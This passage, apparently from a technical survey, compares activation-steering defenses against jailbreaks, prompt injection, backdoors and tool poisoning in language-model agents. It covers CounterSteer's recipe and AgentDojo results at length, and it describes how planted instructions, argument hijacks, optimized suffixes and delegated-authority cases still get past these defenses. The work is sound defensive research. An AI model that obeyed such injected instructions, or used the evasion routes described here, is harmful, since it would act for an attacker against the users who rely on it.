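| $\lambda$ | Attack success | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 38% | 100% |
| 8 | 38% | 100% |
| 16 | 36% | 100% |
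| 32 | 26% | 100% |

A dose of 4 already overshoots the benign average by three times the original excess, yet it stopped fewer than a fifth of the successful attacks. Returning this coordinate to normal at one token would therefore probably have stopped few of them. The edit that worked is better described as a strong push in the opposite direction. On the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B, attack success fell only from 34 to 28 percent at the highest dose, which is within sampling error.

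A large $\lambda$ also distorts the activations of harmless requests more than the (0.5, 4) example suggests. If harmless coordinates are spread evenly around their average, half of them exceed it. A harmless activation of (1.2, 4), for example, is just above the average. With $\lambda = 1$ it becomes (1, 4), a trivial change, but with $\lambda = 32$ it becomes (−5.2, 4). Benign accuracy did not fall in the sweep, but Yu and colleagues counted a completed retry as a success, and overcautious wording or a truncated tool argument triggered an automatic retry in about 4 percent of edited runs on synthetic tasks.

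### Clamping to a normal range

A clamp sets a limit on the coordinate and moves any activation past the limit back to it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) use a clamp they call activation capping against jailbreaks that give the model a harmful character to play. To find the axis, they had three open models play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average activation during role-play from the average when the model answered as its usual self.

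This axis $v$ points toward the behavior they want, so the clamp is a floor $\tau$:

$$h' = h - \min(v^\top h - \tau,\; 0)\,v$$

The same clamp acts as a ceiling when the direction points toward hijacking. It then matches the excess formula with $\lambda = 1$, except that the limit can be set to any value. A ceiling of 1.5 moves the hijacked activation to (1.5, 4) and leaves both harmless activations unchanged.

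Capping one layer had no useful effect, so Lu and colleagues capped a block of adjacent layers at every token. They used layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, and set the floor at the 25th percentile of the coordinates in their role-play and ordinary runs. Harmful responses to 1,100 persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 percent. Performance did not drop overall on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

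That is a good tradeoff, but the protection is partial. The jailbreaks worked 65 to 89 percent of the time without the cap, so a 60 percent cut would leave roughly a quarter to a third of them working. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and floor by comparing settings on these same jailbreaks and benchmarks, which probably makes the result look better than it is. They then replayed a few long conversations with the chosen setting. In one, Qwen still accepted the role of an insider-trading broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

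The 25th percentile is close to the average coordinate of the model's ordinary responses, so a floor set there probably gives many of them a small push. Capping may also do little against prompt injection. An assistant that obeys a stranger's email is still behaving like an assistant, so its coordinate on this axis may look normal. Lu and colleagues did not test this, and they ran no models with reasoning switched on.

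### Correcting only the tokens past a boundary

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, separate the point at which an edit begins from the point to which it moves the activation. They train a classifier on 50 pairs of good and bad responses and use its decision boundary $m$ as the trigger. Written for a direction that points toward the unwanted behavior (theirs points the other way), one version moves any token past the boundary to a fixed target $s$:

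$$h' = h - (d^\top h - s)\,d \quad \text{if } d^\top h > m$$

The other version reflects the token across the boundary, with a strength $\alpha$ that is 1 for a full reflection:

$$h' = h - 2\alpha\,(d^\top h - m)\,d \quad \text{if } d^\top h > m$$

If the boundary is 2 and the target is 1, both versions move the hijacked activation to (1, 4) and leave both harmless ones alone. But if a borderline token has a coordinate of 2.1, the target version moves it to 1, while reflection moves it only to 1.9. Reflection therefore changes a harmless token less when the classifier narrowly misflags it, but it also corrects a borderline attack less.

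Herbster and colleagues tested these edits against system prompts that told the model to lie about its own mistakes or to dismiss distressed users. On Llama-3.3-70B, a fixed addition and both boundary edits raised honesty to between 62 and 77 out of 100, with coherence between 87 and 89. The fixed addition lowered general benchmark scores the most and caused much more repetition in long conversations. Moving tokens to a target reduced general ability only in the honesty test on Llama, and reflection preserved ability best. Selectivity thus reduced side effects more than it improved the repair. However, a system prompt that tells the model to lie affects the whole conversation, while an injected sentence in one email may leave a much weaker trace.

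### A constraint that protects harmless activations

Thresholds rely on a single coordinate to tell attacks from harmless requests. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, use the whole activation. Their edit multiplies it by a matrix and adds the result:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta h, \qquad \Delta = \tilde{\Delta} P$$

They build $\Delta$ so that $\Delta h$ is close to zero for benign prompts and close to a refusal vector $r$ for malicious ones. The procedure has three steps:

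1. Collect activations from about 14,000 benign prompts and find the directions in which these activations have almost no component. The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of an activation in those directions, which mathematicians call the null space of the benign data.
2. Collect activations from 2,000 malicious prompts and fit $\tilde{\Delta}$ by least squares, so that it turns what $P$ keeps of each one into $r$. A penalty on large entries limits overfitting.
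3. At run time, add $\lambda \Delta h$ at selected middle layers.

In the toy example, suppose that all the benign activations used for fitting are multiples of (0.5, 4). The quantity $8h_1 - h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two coordinates, is zero for all of them and 20 for the hijacked activation. If the desired correction is $r = (-2, 0)$, the matrix is

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

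With $\lambda = 1$, the edit moves (3, 4) to (1, 4) and leaves (0.5, 4) unchanged. But the harmless activation at (1.2, 4) is not on the line, so the edit moves it to (0.64, 4). The guarantee covers only activations like those used for fitting.

Even for those, the guarantee is approximate. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, and activations from 14,000 varied prompts will normally have some component in every direction, so an exact null space would be empty. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the benign components as zero in the 60 percent of directions where they are smallest. Treating more directions this way lets the edit act on attacks in more directions, but it can also disturb benign prompts more.

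Against seven types of jailbreak, the edit raised the average share of attacks stopped from 48 to 92 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, from 21 to 97 percent on Qwen2.5-7B and from 25 to 98 percent on Gemma-2-9B. The average score on four tests of legitimate use changed by less than two points on each model. The constraint matters. When Sheng and colleagues added $r$ to every prompt instead, they stopped nearly all attacks, but Gemma's score for legitimate use fell from 63.8 to 2.4.

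*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which proposes a rival method, found that AlphaSteer gave a worse trade-off between safety and ability than its own approach on three models, most noticeably on Qwen2.5-7B. AlphaSteer also produces refusals, which suit jailbreaks better than injections. The email assistant should ignore the stranger and finish the summary, and a refusal would let the attacker block the user's task. The same constraint could protect benign activations while $\Delta$ supplied a correction other than refusal, but Sheng and colleagues did not test this.

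The table applies each edit to the hijacked activation and both harmless ones.

| Edit | Hijacked (3, 4) | Harmless (0.5, 4) | Harmless (1.2, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract $2d$, restore length | (1.21, 4.85) | (−1.42, 3.77) | (−0.82, 4.10) |
| Remove the projection | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Remove the excess, $\lambda = 1$ | (1, 4) | Unchanged | (1, 4) |
| Remove the excess, $\lambda = 32$ | (−61, 4) | Unchanged | (−5.2, 4) |
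| Clamp at 1.5 | (1.5, 4) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Move to 1 if above 2 | (1, 4) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Null-space edit | (1, 4) | Unchanged | (0.64, 4) |

The edits with a threshold look best here because one coordinate cleanly separates the hijacked request from the harmless ones. In real activations, hijacked and harmless requests overlap, and these edits don't change an attack whose coordinate stays below the threshold.

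### Suppressing the attention that a suffix captures

Some jailbreaks append a suffix of apparent gibberish that an optimizer has tuned to make the model comply. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced the effect of these suffixes to the attention layers. The suffix dominates what attention brings into the last few tokens before the answer begins, while the harmful request contributes very little there. Suppressing the suffix's influence on those tokens at least halved the attacks' success rate, with minimal loss of utility.

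This edit needs neither a clean run nor a direction for harmful content, because it targets an abnormal flow of information between tokens. It is therefore less useful against attacks that don't produce such a flow. Handwritten jailbreaks and ordinary text both showed much weaker dominance than optimized suffixes, and a politely worded instruction in an email would probably not stand out either.

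### Learning a direction without clean examples

All the stored directions and averages so far require someone to have sorted earlier runs into good and bad. That is difficult with a backdoor, a hidden trigger an attacker planted in the model during training, because the defender may not know which prompts set it off. In *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026) compare pairs of prompts that may both be backdoored, relying on the two prompts carrying the same benign meaning in different proportions.

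In the toy example, if (0.5, 4) is taken as purely benign and (3, 4) as purely backdoored, a prompt that is 80 percent benign has the activation (1, 4), and one that is half benign has (1.75, 4). Neither is clean, but subtracting the second from the first gives (−0.75, 0), which points in the direction from the backdoored activation toward the benign one.

Real activations don't mix this neatly, and two prompts also differ in ways unrelated to the backdoor. Zhong and colleagues therefore decompose the activations before steering. They report that this method defends effectively against several backdoor attacks, in some cases better than directions learned from separate datasets do. The defender still has to make one prompt more benign than the other. For prompt injection, a partly sanitized email might help in learning a direction even if some of the attack survived, though Zhong and colleagues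 tested only backdoors.

### Scaling a layer's own update

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, do without a stored direction entirely. Their reference is the prompt itself. They monitor attention entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. It is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when every token gets an equal share. The edit works as follows:

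1. During prefill, average the entropy over the last tokens of the prompt to get a baseline, $H_{\text{base}}$.
2. During generation, compute the entropy $H_t$ over the most recent tokens and subtract the baseline and a small allowance $\delta$, so that $\Delta H_t = H_t - H_{\text{base}} - \delta$.
3. Divide this difference by its typical recent size, convert it to a number $\eta_t$ between 0 and 1, and smooth it over time: $C_t = \rho\,C_{t-1} + (1-\rho)\,\eta_t$, where $\rho$ sets how long earlier values count.
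4. Use $C_t$ to scale what the layer adds to the residual stream at recent tokens.

If $h_{\text{in}}$ enters the layer and $h_{\text{out}}$ leaves it, the edited output is

$$h' = h_{\text{in}} + \omega_t\,(h_{\text{out}} - h_{\text{in}}), \qquad \omega_t = \max(-1,\; 1 - \beta C_t)$$

where $\beta$ sets the sensitivity. Suppose the layer moves the toy activation from (1, 4) to (3, 4). With $\omega_t = 0.5$ the output is (2, 4), with $\omega_t = 0$ it is (1, 4), and with $\omega_t = -1$ it is (−1, 4).

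On Llama-3.1-8B, the average share of jailbreaks stopped rose from 38 to 97 percent across seven types of attack. Refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding questions fell from 5.6 to 1.4 percent, so the gain did not come from refusing more often. The model kept 94 percent of its generation speed. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better than Llama, stopping 98 percent of attacks and refusing 0.6 percent of harmless questions. Gemma-2-9B did worse, stopping 89 percent and refusing 6.8 percent. Other models benefited less. On Qwen3-8B, for example, the share of jailbreaks stopped rose only from 66.7 to 68.4 percent.

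Dang and colleagues also tested the method on the Llama model with one part removed at a time. Refusals of harmless questions rose to 78 percent without the prompt's baseline and to 83 percent without the smoothing. When $\omega_t$ could not go below zero, the method stopped only 42 percent of attacks, barely more than the undefended model. Most of the protection therefore comes from reversing the layer's update rather than damping it. It is less clear why the reversal makes the model refuse attacks but not harmless questions.

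The tests covered only jailbreaks and left adaptive attacks to future work. In an agent, the tokens that set the baseline may include the attacker's text, which could make a later deviation look smaller.

Comparisons between these methods are unreliable even on the same model. Surgical, an earlier method that adjusts the refusal vector to reduce false refusals, stopped 80 percent of jailbreaks on Qwen2.5-7B in tests by Sheng and colleagues but only 40 percent in tests by Dang and colleagues, although six of the seven attack types had the same names. Each group configured Surgical itself, so the margin by which a new method beats it depends heavily on that configuration.

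### When an edit leaves the normal range

A model's later layers learn to process the activations that its earlier layers produce. A large edit can create an activation that no text would produce, and training doesn't guarantee how the later layers will respond to it.

The toy activation (−61, 4) shows one way this causes damage. Layers in current language models typically rescale an activation to a standard length before using it. The content coordinate is 0.8 of the length in the original activation (3, 4) but only about 0.07 after the edit, so the next layer receives almost no information about the emails. With thousands of coordinates, the effect is usually much milder, which may be why benign accuracy held up for Yu and colleagues.

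Restoring the activation's length stops it from growing, but its coordinate along $d$ can still end up far from its usual values. Russinovich's doses range from 5 to 12 standard deviations of that coordinate in his fitting data. A shift that large will usually move the coordinate well beyond the values in those data, even after rescaling pulls it back a little. A clamp keeps the coordinate within its limit, but the model may still never produce that value in combination with the other coordinates.

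The same dose can also be mild at one layer and extreme at another. *Selective Steering* (2026) shows that activation length grows quickly in the early layers and again near the output. Defenders therefore need to scale the dose to each layer, as Russinovich does with standard deviations. *Selective Steering* also restricts its rotations to layers where the two groups' averages point in opposite directions.

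Pushing activations outside their normal range often changes the text noticeably. When Lu and colleagues steered hard away from the Assistant, Llama and Gemma drifted into mystical, poetic prose. In the compassion test by Herbster and colleagues, high fixed doses severely damaged coherence beyond layer 30. Attack success rates don't measure this damage, so Herbster and colleagues checked how improbable the steered text was under the unsteered model with a benign system prompt. This check requires a second pass over the finished text but no clean run of the attacked request.

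Several small edits may be safer than one large one. Lu and colleagues needed to clamp activations at 8 to 16 layers when they moved each one no further than its limit, while Yu and colleagues needed a multiplier of 32 when they edited a single token at one layer. The two groups worked on different attacks, so the comparison is only suggestive. However, spreading an edit over more layers or tokens gives it more places to interfere with legitimate work.

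## Editing all untrusted text on every request

CounterSteer, a defense that Russinovich of Microsoft published in September 2026, edits every token of every tool result at three layers on every request, whether or not anything looks suspicious. The edit subtracts a fixed vector from each token's activation, then restores the activation's original length. Most of the work goes into finding a direction and strength for the subtraction that can be applied to all of an agent's input without impairing the agent too much.

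### Five steps from paired episodes to a fixed edit

The method starts with paired episodes. Russinovich plants an instruction in a harmless record and varies how much authority it claims. The instruction may claim no authority, claim it softly or firmly, or state outright that it replaces earlier instructions. He also varies the voice, the requested action, and whether the surrounding context tells the model to follow instructions found in the record. For gpt-oss-20b, he used 24 versions of each of 24 records, making 576 episodes. The model obeys some versions and resists others. He saves the model's activations on the planted instruction's tokens and averages them.

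The second step computes a candidate direction at each layer by subtracting the average for resisted episodes from the average for followed ones. Done naively, this would also pick up differences in topic. Suppose that a two-number activation holds a "follow" coordinate (2 if the model obeys, 0 if it resists) and a "topic" coordinate (8 for payroll emails, 0 for travel emails). The model obeys three of four payroll emails and one of four travel emails. The followed episodes then average (2, 6) and the resisted ones (0, 2), so the difference is (2, 4), which is mostly topic. Russinovich avoids this by first subtracting from each activation the average of its group $g$, meaning the episodes that share its record and its delegation setting:

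$$\tilde h_i = h_i - \bar h_{g(i)}, \qquad d = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{followed}}(\tilde h) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{resisted}}(\tilde h)$$

In the example, every topic coordinate becomes zero and the difference becomes (1.5, 0). Later versions of the recipe also group by requested action, so the direction doesn't simply separate one kind of attack from another.

The third step screens the candidates. Russinovich fits the direction on separate parts of the data and measures how well the results agree by their cosine (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones), with 0.70 as a reference. He also withholds one whole level of claimed authority and checks that the direction still separates followed from resisted episodes there, with an AUROC of at least 0.65. A direction that only recognized particular phrases should fail this check. The thresholds are a rough guide, since the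 direction for GLM-4.5-Air had an agreement score of 0.31 to 0.33 and still passed the later causal test.

That test is the fourth step, which checks the direction by both subtracting and adding it. Adding it raised attack success by 11 to 22 percentage points on gpt-oss-20b, by 14 on Qwen3-30B, and from 62 to 83 percent on GLM-4.5-Air. Gemma-4-31B already obeyed every injection in its test set, so adding the direction could not raise the rate, and the direction has passed only the subtraction half of the test. To rule out doses that work by making the model passive, a separate check rejects any dose that makes the model fail to act more often than the undefended model on requests with no attack.

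In the last step, Russinovich refits the direction on the full set of records and searches for layers and a dose that pass the guard. He then keeps the direction, layers and dose unchanged. On gpt-oss-20b, for example, the edit subtracts 8.06 standard deviations at layers 12, 16 and 20. It applies only during prefill.

The recipe is not fully automatic. On gpt-oss-20b, Russinovich mixed in some of the direction that separates user text from tool output, and the search covered at least 16 directions, 16 doses and 20 variants. Such a long search can easily favor a configuration that happens to suit the development data. One alternative configuration let through 6.3 percent of argument hijacks in web pages, compared with 12.6 percent for the chosen one. But on held-out data, the alternative let through 16.7 percent, compared with 4.2 percent. Russinovich, who had committed in advance to a single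 run on the test data, rejected it. Later models needed much less searching, and the whole recipe for Llama-3.1-8B used three candidate directions.

### Why there is no gate

Several related defenses use a gate, a rule that decides whether to apply the edit. Usually a probe scores the activations, and the defense applies the edit only if the score passes a threshold. An attacker can then avoid the edit by finding words that score below the threshold. CounterSteer edits all untrusted text on every request, so the attacker has to write an injection that still works after the edit.

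Attackers can still sometimes evade the defense after the gate is removed. A fixed dose acts as a kind of threshold, because an instruction that depends only weakly on the edited direction can survive the subtraction. Bland corrections to a tool argument often survive it for this reason.

A drawback of CounterSteer is that it applies the full edit to every tool result, although almost none contain an attack in normal use. A gated defense can leave most of these results unedited, while CounterSteer can only adjust its dose. CounterSteer also depends on a clean boundary between trusted and untrusted text. If the user pastes in a paragraph from a web page that contains an attack, the paragraph becomes part of the user's turn and CounterSteer doesn't edit it.

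### Results on five models

AgentDojo pairs user tasks with attacker tasks in 629 combinations. Russinovich tested every model on the same 180 combinations, drawn from all four AgentDojo environments. The last column gives benign utility as a percentage of what the undefended model completed.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
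| Qwen3-30B | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

These are large reductions, and on gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B the edit didn't turn any failed attack into a successful one. Under attack, gpt-oss-20b also finished more of its users' tasks with the defense than without it (73.9 percent of its normal level, compared with 62.5), presumably because hijacked runs often abandon the task. The utility figures are imprecise because they rest on about 56 tasks, so one task changes a score by nearly two points. Gemma's loss of four tasks is not statistically significant. Llama completes only 13 to 15 of the 56 tasks with no defense at all, so its perfect score shows very little.

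The attack figures depend on how many tokens the model may generate in each turn. AgentDojo's checker tests whether the attacker's goal was achieved, so it can't distinguish a model that refused from one that ran out of tokens while complying. Russinovich first gave gpt-oss-20b 768 tokens per turn. When he raised this to 4,096, attack success in the undefended runs that had been cut short rose from 15.6 to 51.1 percent. The defended model's overall rate rose only from 6.8 to 7.9 percent. Qwen3-30B needs the larger budget even for harmless tasks, because it can use up 768 tokens before it finishes reasoning. It completed 41.1 percent of these tasks with 768 tokens and 87.5 percent with 4,096. The table uses 4,096 tokens for every model except GLM-4.5-Air, which had 8,192. The attack rates are still best read as lower bounds, though a reading of the gpt-oss-20b transcripts found only three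 undefended episodes that stopped partway through obeying, and no defended ones.

The 94.4 percent for gpt-oss-20b also depends on converting unusual Unicode spaces and dashes to ordinary ones. The model often writes these characters, and AgentDojo's checker rejects an answer that contains them in a required string. Without the conversion, benign utility is 85.2 percent. The conversion seems fair for text that a person will read, but less fair for a file name or an account reference, where the wrong kind of hyphen could make a real tool call fail.

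Russinovich also used AgentDojo during development, so it was not an untouched test set. He compared configurations on it and used one of the Qwen3-30B runs to select the dose. The single held-out runs on his own attack collections are a cleaner test in this respect. When web pages carried instructions to call an attacker's tool, the attack success rate fell from 98.1 percent to zero (none of 52) on both gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. For argument hijacks in web pages, it fell from 96.2 to 13.5 percent on gpt-oss-20b and from 100 to 17.3 percent on Qwen3-30B. Gemma was tested on new pages, wordings and templates all at once, and 2 of 52 argument hijacks and none of the tool hijacks succeeded.

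The defense also failed against some attacks. On GLM-4.5-Air, multi-turn tool hijacks succeeded 94.8 percent of the time without the defense and 78.1 percent with it, although the same configuration had cut argument hijacks from 80.8 to 1.9 percent. On Llama, no usable dose stopped argument hijacks in web pages. The recipe therefore doesn't guarantee equal protection against every kind of attack, even on a model where the direction passes the causal test.

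On AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer and more open-ended tasks, the security results were similar but the utility results were worse. Attack success fell from 39.3 to 3.1 percent on gpt-oss-20b and from 48.2 to 2.1 percent on Qwen3-30B. GLM-4.5-Air, which had lost no benign utility on AgentDojo, kept only 78.8 percent of it on AgentDyn.

### The attacks that survived

All 14 attacks that succeeded against the defended gpt-oss-20b on AgentDojo occurred in tasks with delegated authority, where the user had told the model to follow instructions in a file or message.

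| Type of task | Attacks succeeding, undefended | Attacks succeeding, defended |
|---|---|---|
| User delegated authority | 29 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| User did not delegate | 55 of 141 | 0 of 141 |

The edit weakens whatever makes the retrieved text itself read as a command. In an ordinary task, the model has no other reason to obey the injected text. When the user delegates authority to a file, the model does have another reason, because the user has asked it to do what the file says, and the edit doesn't change that request. The transcripts support this account, because when the attack still succeeds, the model cites the user's permission rather than mistaking the injected text for the user's own words.

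The activations are also consistent with this account. When the context grants authority to the planted instruction, the signal that CounterSteer subtracts is weak or absent. A control in which the context only mentioned or denied such authority indicated that the grant itself causes this. The direction also failed to generalize until Russinovich varied delegation in the fitting data.

Russinovich devised this division after looking at the failures, which normally calls for some suspicion, but the rule uses only the wording of the user's request, and he applied it the same way to the defended and undefended runs. With 141 cases, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7 percent. The pattern is also less clear on other models. On Qwen3-30B, 5 of the 13 surviving attacks involved no delegation. On GLM-4.5-Air, 7 of the 10 surviving attacks came from one task that told the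 model to follow a file precisely, and he classes only two or three as real confusion about who was giving orders.

He treats delegated authority as out of scope because he considers obeying the file arguably correct. This is hard to accept from the user's side, since someone who asks an assistant to work through a to-do list hasn't agreed to whatever a stranger adds to it. The overall rate of 7.9 percent is therefore the better guide to how often an agent would act for an attacker in this mix of tasks, while the zero is evidence about how the defense works. Stopping the remaining attacks would require some way to limit what the user's permission covers, which editing the activations doesn't provide.

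### Filters, prompts and CachePrune

Russinovich ran other defenses on the same 180 AgentDojo cases, each against its own undefended baseline. He compared three kinds of alternative:

- **Text filters.** PromptGuard-2, PIGuard and a detector built on the language model DeBERTa read each tool result and replace it if they flag it.
- **Prompt-level defenses.** Spotlighting marks where untrusted text begins and ends, a sandwich repeats the user's instruction after the retrieved text, and a reminder adds a warning.
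- **CachePrune.** This method, from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), also changes the model's internals. It uses an attribution score to find which of the results stored during prefill make the model treat data as instructions, and then blanks them out.

The table gives the results for gpt-oss-20b. Undefended attack success was between 46.6 and 48.9 percent in all of these runs.

| Defense | Attack success | Successes without delegation | Benign utility | Tasks completed under attack |
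|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 59 | 100% | 55.1% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 0 | 90.6% | 71.6% |
| CachePrune | 21.6% | 15 | 88.7% | 68.8% |
| Reminder | 27.3% | 33 | 88.7% | 57.4% |
| Sandwich | 31.6% | 31 | 88.2% | 60.9% |
| Spotlighting | 42.0% | 46 | 92.5% | 61.6% |
| PromptGuard-2 | 20.5% | 21 | 100% | 31.1% |
| DeBERTa filter | 3.4% | 4 | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| PIGuard | 1.1% | 1 | 58.2% | 10.6% |

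CounterSteer's figures differ from the earlier 7.9 and 94.4 percent because they come from another run of the same configuration, and the model's output isn't perfectly repeatable on this hardware. A gap of one or two points between defenses therefore means little.

PIGuard and the DeBERTa filter stopped more attacks than CounterSteer, but they also deleted 56 and 61 percent of harmless tool messages. PromptGuard-2 deleted no harmless messages, but under attack it removes the whole poisoned message, including information the user needed. These losses are partly due to Russinovich's use of AgentDojo's standard arrangement, which replaces the whole message. A gentler version that removes only the suspicious sentences might well have let the model complete more of the users' tasks.

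CachePrune may also have been at a disadvantage on gpt-oss-20b. Russinovich wrote his own version because no public code existed, and he first tested it in the setting it was designed for, where it reduced attack success from 51 to 1 percent. But its attribution score is computed at the first token of the model's answer, and a reasoning model like gpt-oss-20b starts by thinking. On the fitting examples, the score was exactly zero at that token, and the runs that obeyed the attack first differed from those that resisted it 4 to 36 tokens later. On Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't reason first, the security gap disappeared: CachePrune let through 4.5 percent of attacks and CounterSteer 5.0 percent, though CachePrune kept only 80 percent of benign utility.

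The ranking changes in other ways between models. On Llama, PIGuard let through 0.6 percent of attacks and kept 92.3 percent of benign utility, arguably a better result than CounterSteer's. Russinovich's explanation is that Llama completes so few tasks that a filter's false alarms can disrupt few of them. Spotlighting raised attack success on Llama from 10.0 to 12.8 percent. On Qwen3-30B, CounterSteer and the DeBERTa filter let through similar shares of attacks (7.2 and 8.9 percent), but the filter kept only 54.9 percent of benign utility.

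CounterSteer did not clearly outperform two stronger defenses, AGRI and SecAlign. AGRI, which intervenes only when a probe fires, let through fewer attacks than CounterSteer on gpt-oss-20b (6.2 percent) but kept only 78 percent of benign utility. On Qwen3-30B it let through more (10.0 percent), with no measured loss of utility. SecAlign, which fine-tunes the model's weights, did not differ significantly from CounterSteer on AgentDojo.

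CounterSteer's developer ran this entire comparison himself. He disclosed many results that count against his method, released the code and model outputs, and gave every defense its own baseline, so there is no particular reason to distrust the figures. But he also tuned his method for gpt-oss-20b through a long search, and he had to reconstruct two of the rival defenses. CounterSteer's large advantage over prompt-level defenses on the more capable models will probably hold up, but its smaller advantages over CachePrune and AGRI need independent testing.

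### The price of a stronger dose

A higher dose stops more attacks but also disrupts more harmless work. Russinovich measured this trade-off for gpt-oss-20b on AgentDojo in a separate run. The scoring for that run did not correct for unusual spaces and dashes, so all its utility figures are lower than the 94.4 percent above.

| Dose, in standard deviations | Attack success | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|
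| 0 | 47.5% | 100% |
| 3.0 | 31.1% | 92.2% |
| 4.12 | 24.9% | 86.3% |
| 5.5 | 14.7% | 86.3% |
| 6.7 | 10.7% | 84.3% |
| 8.06 (deployed) | 8.5% | 82.0% |

The model loses nearly 14 points of utility at a dose of 4.12. Raising the dose from there to the deployed level reduces utility by only about 4 more points and cuts attack success by two thirds, so there is little reason to use a weak dose on this model. Argument hijacks are especially sensitive to the dose. Reducing it by a fifth raised their success on one set of web pages from 9.6 to 59.6 percent. One still lower dose was worse than no defense.

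Qwen3-30B behaves differently. At the deployed dose of 12 standard deviations, it lost 5.4 points of benign utility and let through 9.4 percent of attacks. At 14, it let through 3.3 percent but lost 19.6 points, and at 16 it lost 39.3 points. The effect of dose therefore needs to be measured separately for each model.

Finding a better direction may not do much to reduce the loss of benign utility. Russinovich replaced the fitted direction on gpt-oss-20b with two random directions of the same strength. These lowered benign utility by 21.8 and 27.3 points, compared with 14.5 for the fitted one, in an older run with the 768-token budget. The differences were not statistically significant, so the safest reading is that random directions harm utility at least about as much. Much of the damage seems to come from pushing activations this hard in any direction.

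On one set of tool hijacks, the fitted direction held attack success to 2.6 percent, compared with 19.1 percent for a matched random direction. On the fitting data, attack success with random directions ranged from zero to 47.7 percent, so a researcher who checked only that attacks failed could mistake a lucky random direction for a working defense. With only six random draws for comparison, the fitted direction's advantage on the tool hijacks wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.125). The two-way causal test is better evidence that the fitted direction does something specific.

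### Reasoning about edited text

An ordinary benchmark question contains no tool result, so CounterSteer does not edit it and the model's answers do not change. To measure how editing affects reading, Russinovich put the questions inside a tool result that CounterSteer edits and gave them to gpt-oss-20b.

| Test | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 81.0% | 70.2% |
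| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 67.2% | 52.0% |

The 15.2-point loss on IFEval is partly intended, because IFEval items consist of instructions and the edit makes the model less inclined to follow instructions in untrusted text. The loss would still matter to a user who wants the agent to follow a retrieved style guide or setup manual.

The 10.8-point loss on multiple choice is harder to excuse, since the model only has to compare some options. Russinovich varied the position of the correct answer to find the source of the loss. Accuracy didn't fall when the correct answer was the first option, but it fell by 9 to 12 points when the answer was in any later position. In about half of the failures, the model chose a wrong option, often the first, and in the rest it kept quoting the question until it ran out of tokens. An agent picking the best of several retrieved hotels or job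 applicants could plausibly make the same kind of error. It isn't clear why mathematics isn't affected in the same way.

The edit also makes summaries somewhat worse. Russinovich had another language model judge whether summaries and other outputs written with the defense on were equivalent to the undefended model's. On one set of web pages, 38.5 percent were, compared with 46.2 percent when the undefended model was run a second time. Both figures are low because the judge penalizes many changes of wording. Over four sets of tasks, the edit lowered the equivalence rate by roughly 7 to 9 points beyond this natural variation, and when Russinovich read the outputs himself, he found that some facts were missing. For the assistant that summarizes emails, this may be the most relevant drawback, and AgentDojo's pass-or-fail checks would mostly miss it.

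### Poisoned tool descriptions

An attacker can also put instructions in a tool's description, a technique called tool poisoning. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), where the model reads each tool's description before calling any tool. CounterSteer edits only tool results, and its threat model assumes that the attacker doesn't control the descriptions, so it doesn't protect against tool poisoning.

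Evidence from tool results may not apply to tool descriptions. *MCP-ITP* (2026) reports that earlier injection methods lose most of their effectiveness when the attacker moves them from a tool's output to its description, and treats tool poisoning as a separate, harder problem that needs its own attacks. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) found that several existing agent defenses also transferred poorly to descriptions that redirect an agent even when it never uses the poisoned tool.

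*Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents* (2026) tested steering against tool poisoning on the *MCPTox* (2025) benchmark, using Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode. It compared three ways to produce the steering vector. The first took a difference between group averages, much like CounterSteer's direction. The second filtered the vector through a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, to keep only selected features. The third used a hypernetwork, which generates a new steering vector for each input.

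Both fixed vectors could substantially change how often the model resisted, but for different reasons. The difference of averages often worked by making the attack less salient to the model, while the filtered vector often broke loops in which the model's reasoning kept reinforcing itself. Neither gain came simply from more refusals, which is good for users, who want the agent to carry on with the task. However, breaking a loop does not mean the model recognizes that a tool description has no authority to give orders, so the filtered vector might not stop a poisoned description that persuades the model without a loop. The hypernetwork could produce stronger defenses, but it was very sensitive to the target outputs used in training and could easily steer the model too hard.

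The results are early and cover one small model. *MCPTox* builds its attacks from patterns people designed in advance, without optimizing them against any particular defense. Tool descriptions are also supposed to influence the model. They explain when to use a tool and how to fill in its arguments, often in the same imperative style as an attack. An edit that weakens every instruction in a description could therefore stop the attack but leave the agent unable to use the tool properly, so the researchers call for tests of harmless tool use alongside any defense rate.

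## Editing only when a detector fires

A gated defense tries to spare harmless requests the cost of CounterSteer's constant edit. It involves two decisions: the gate determines whether to act, and the repair determines what changes. For a repair that edits activations,

$$h' = h + g(h)\,e(h)$$

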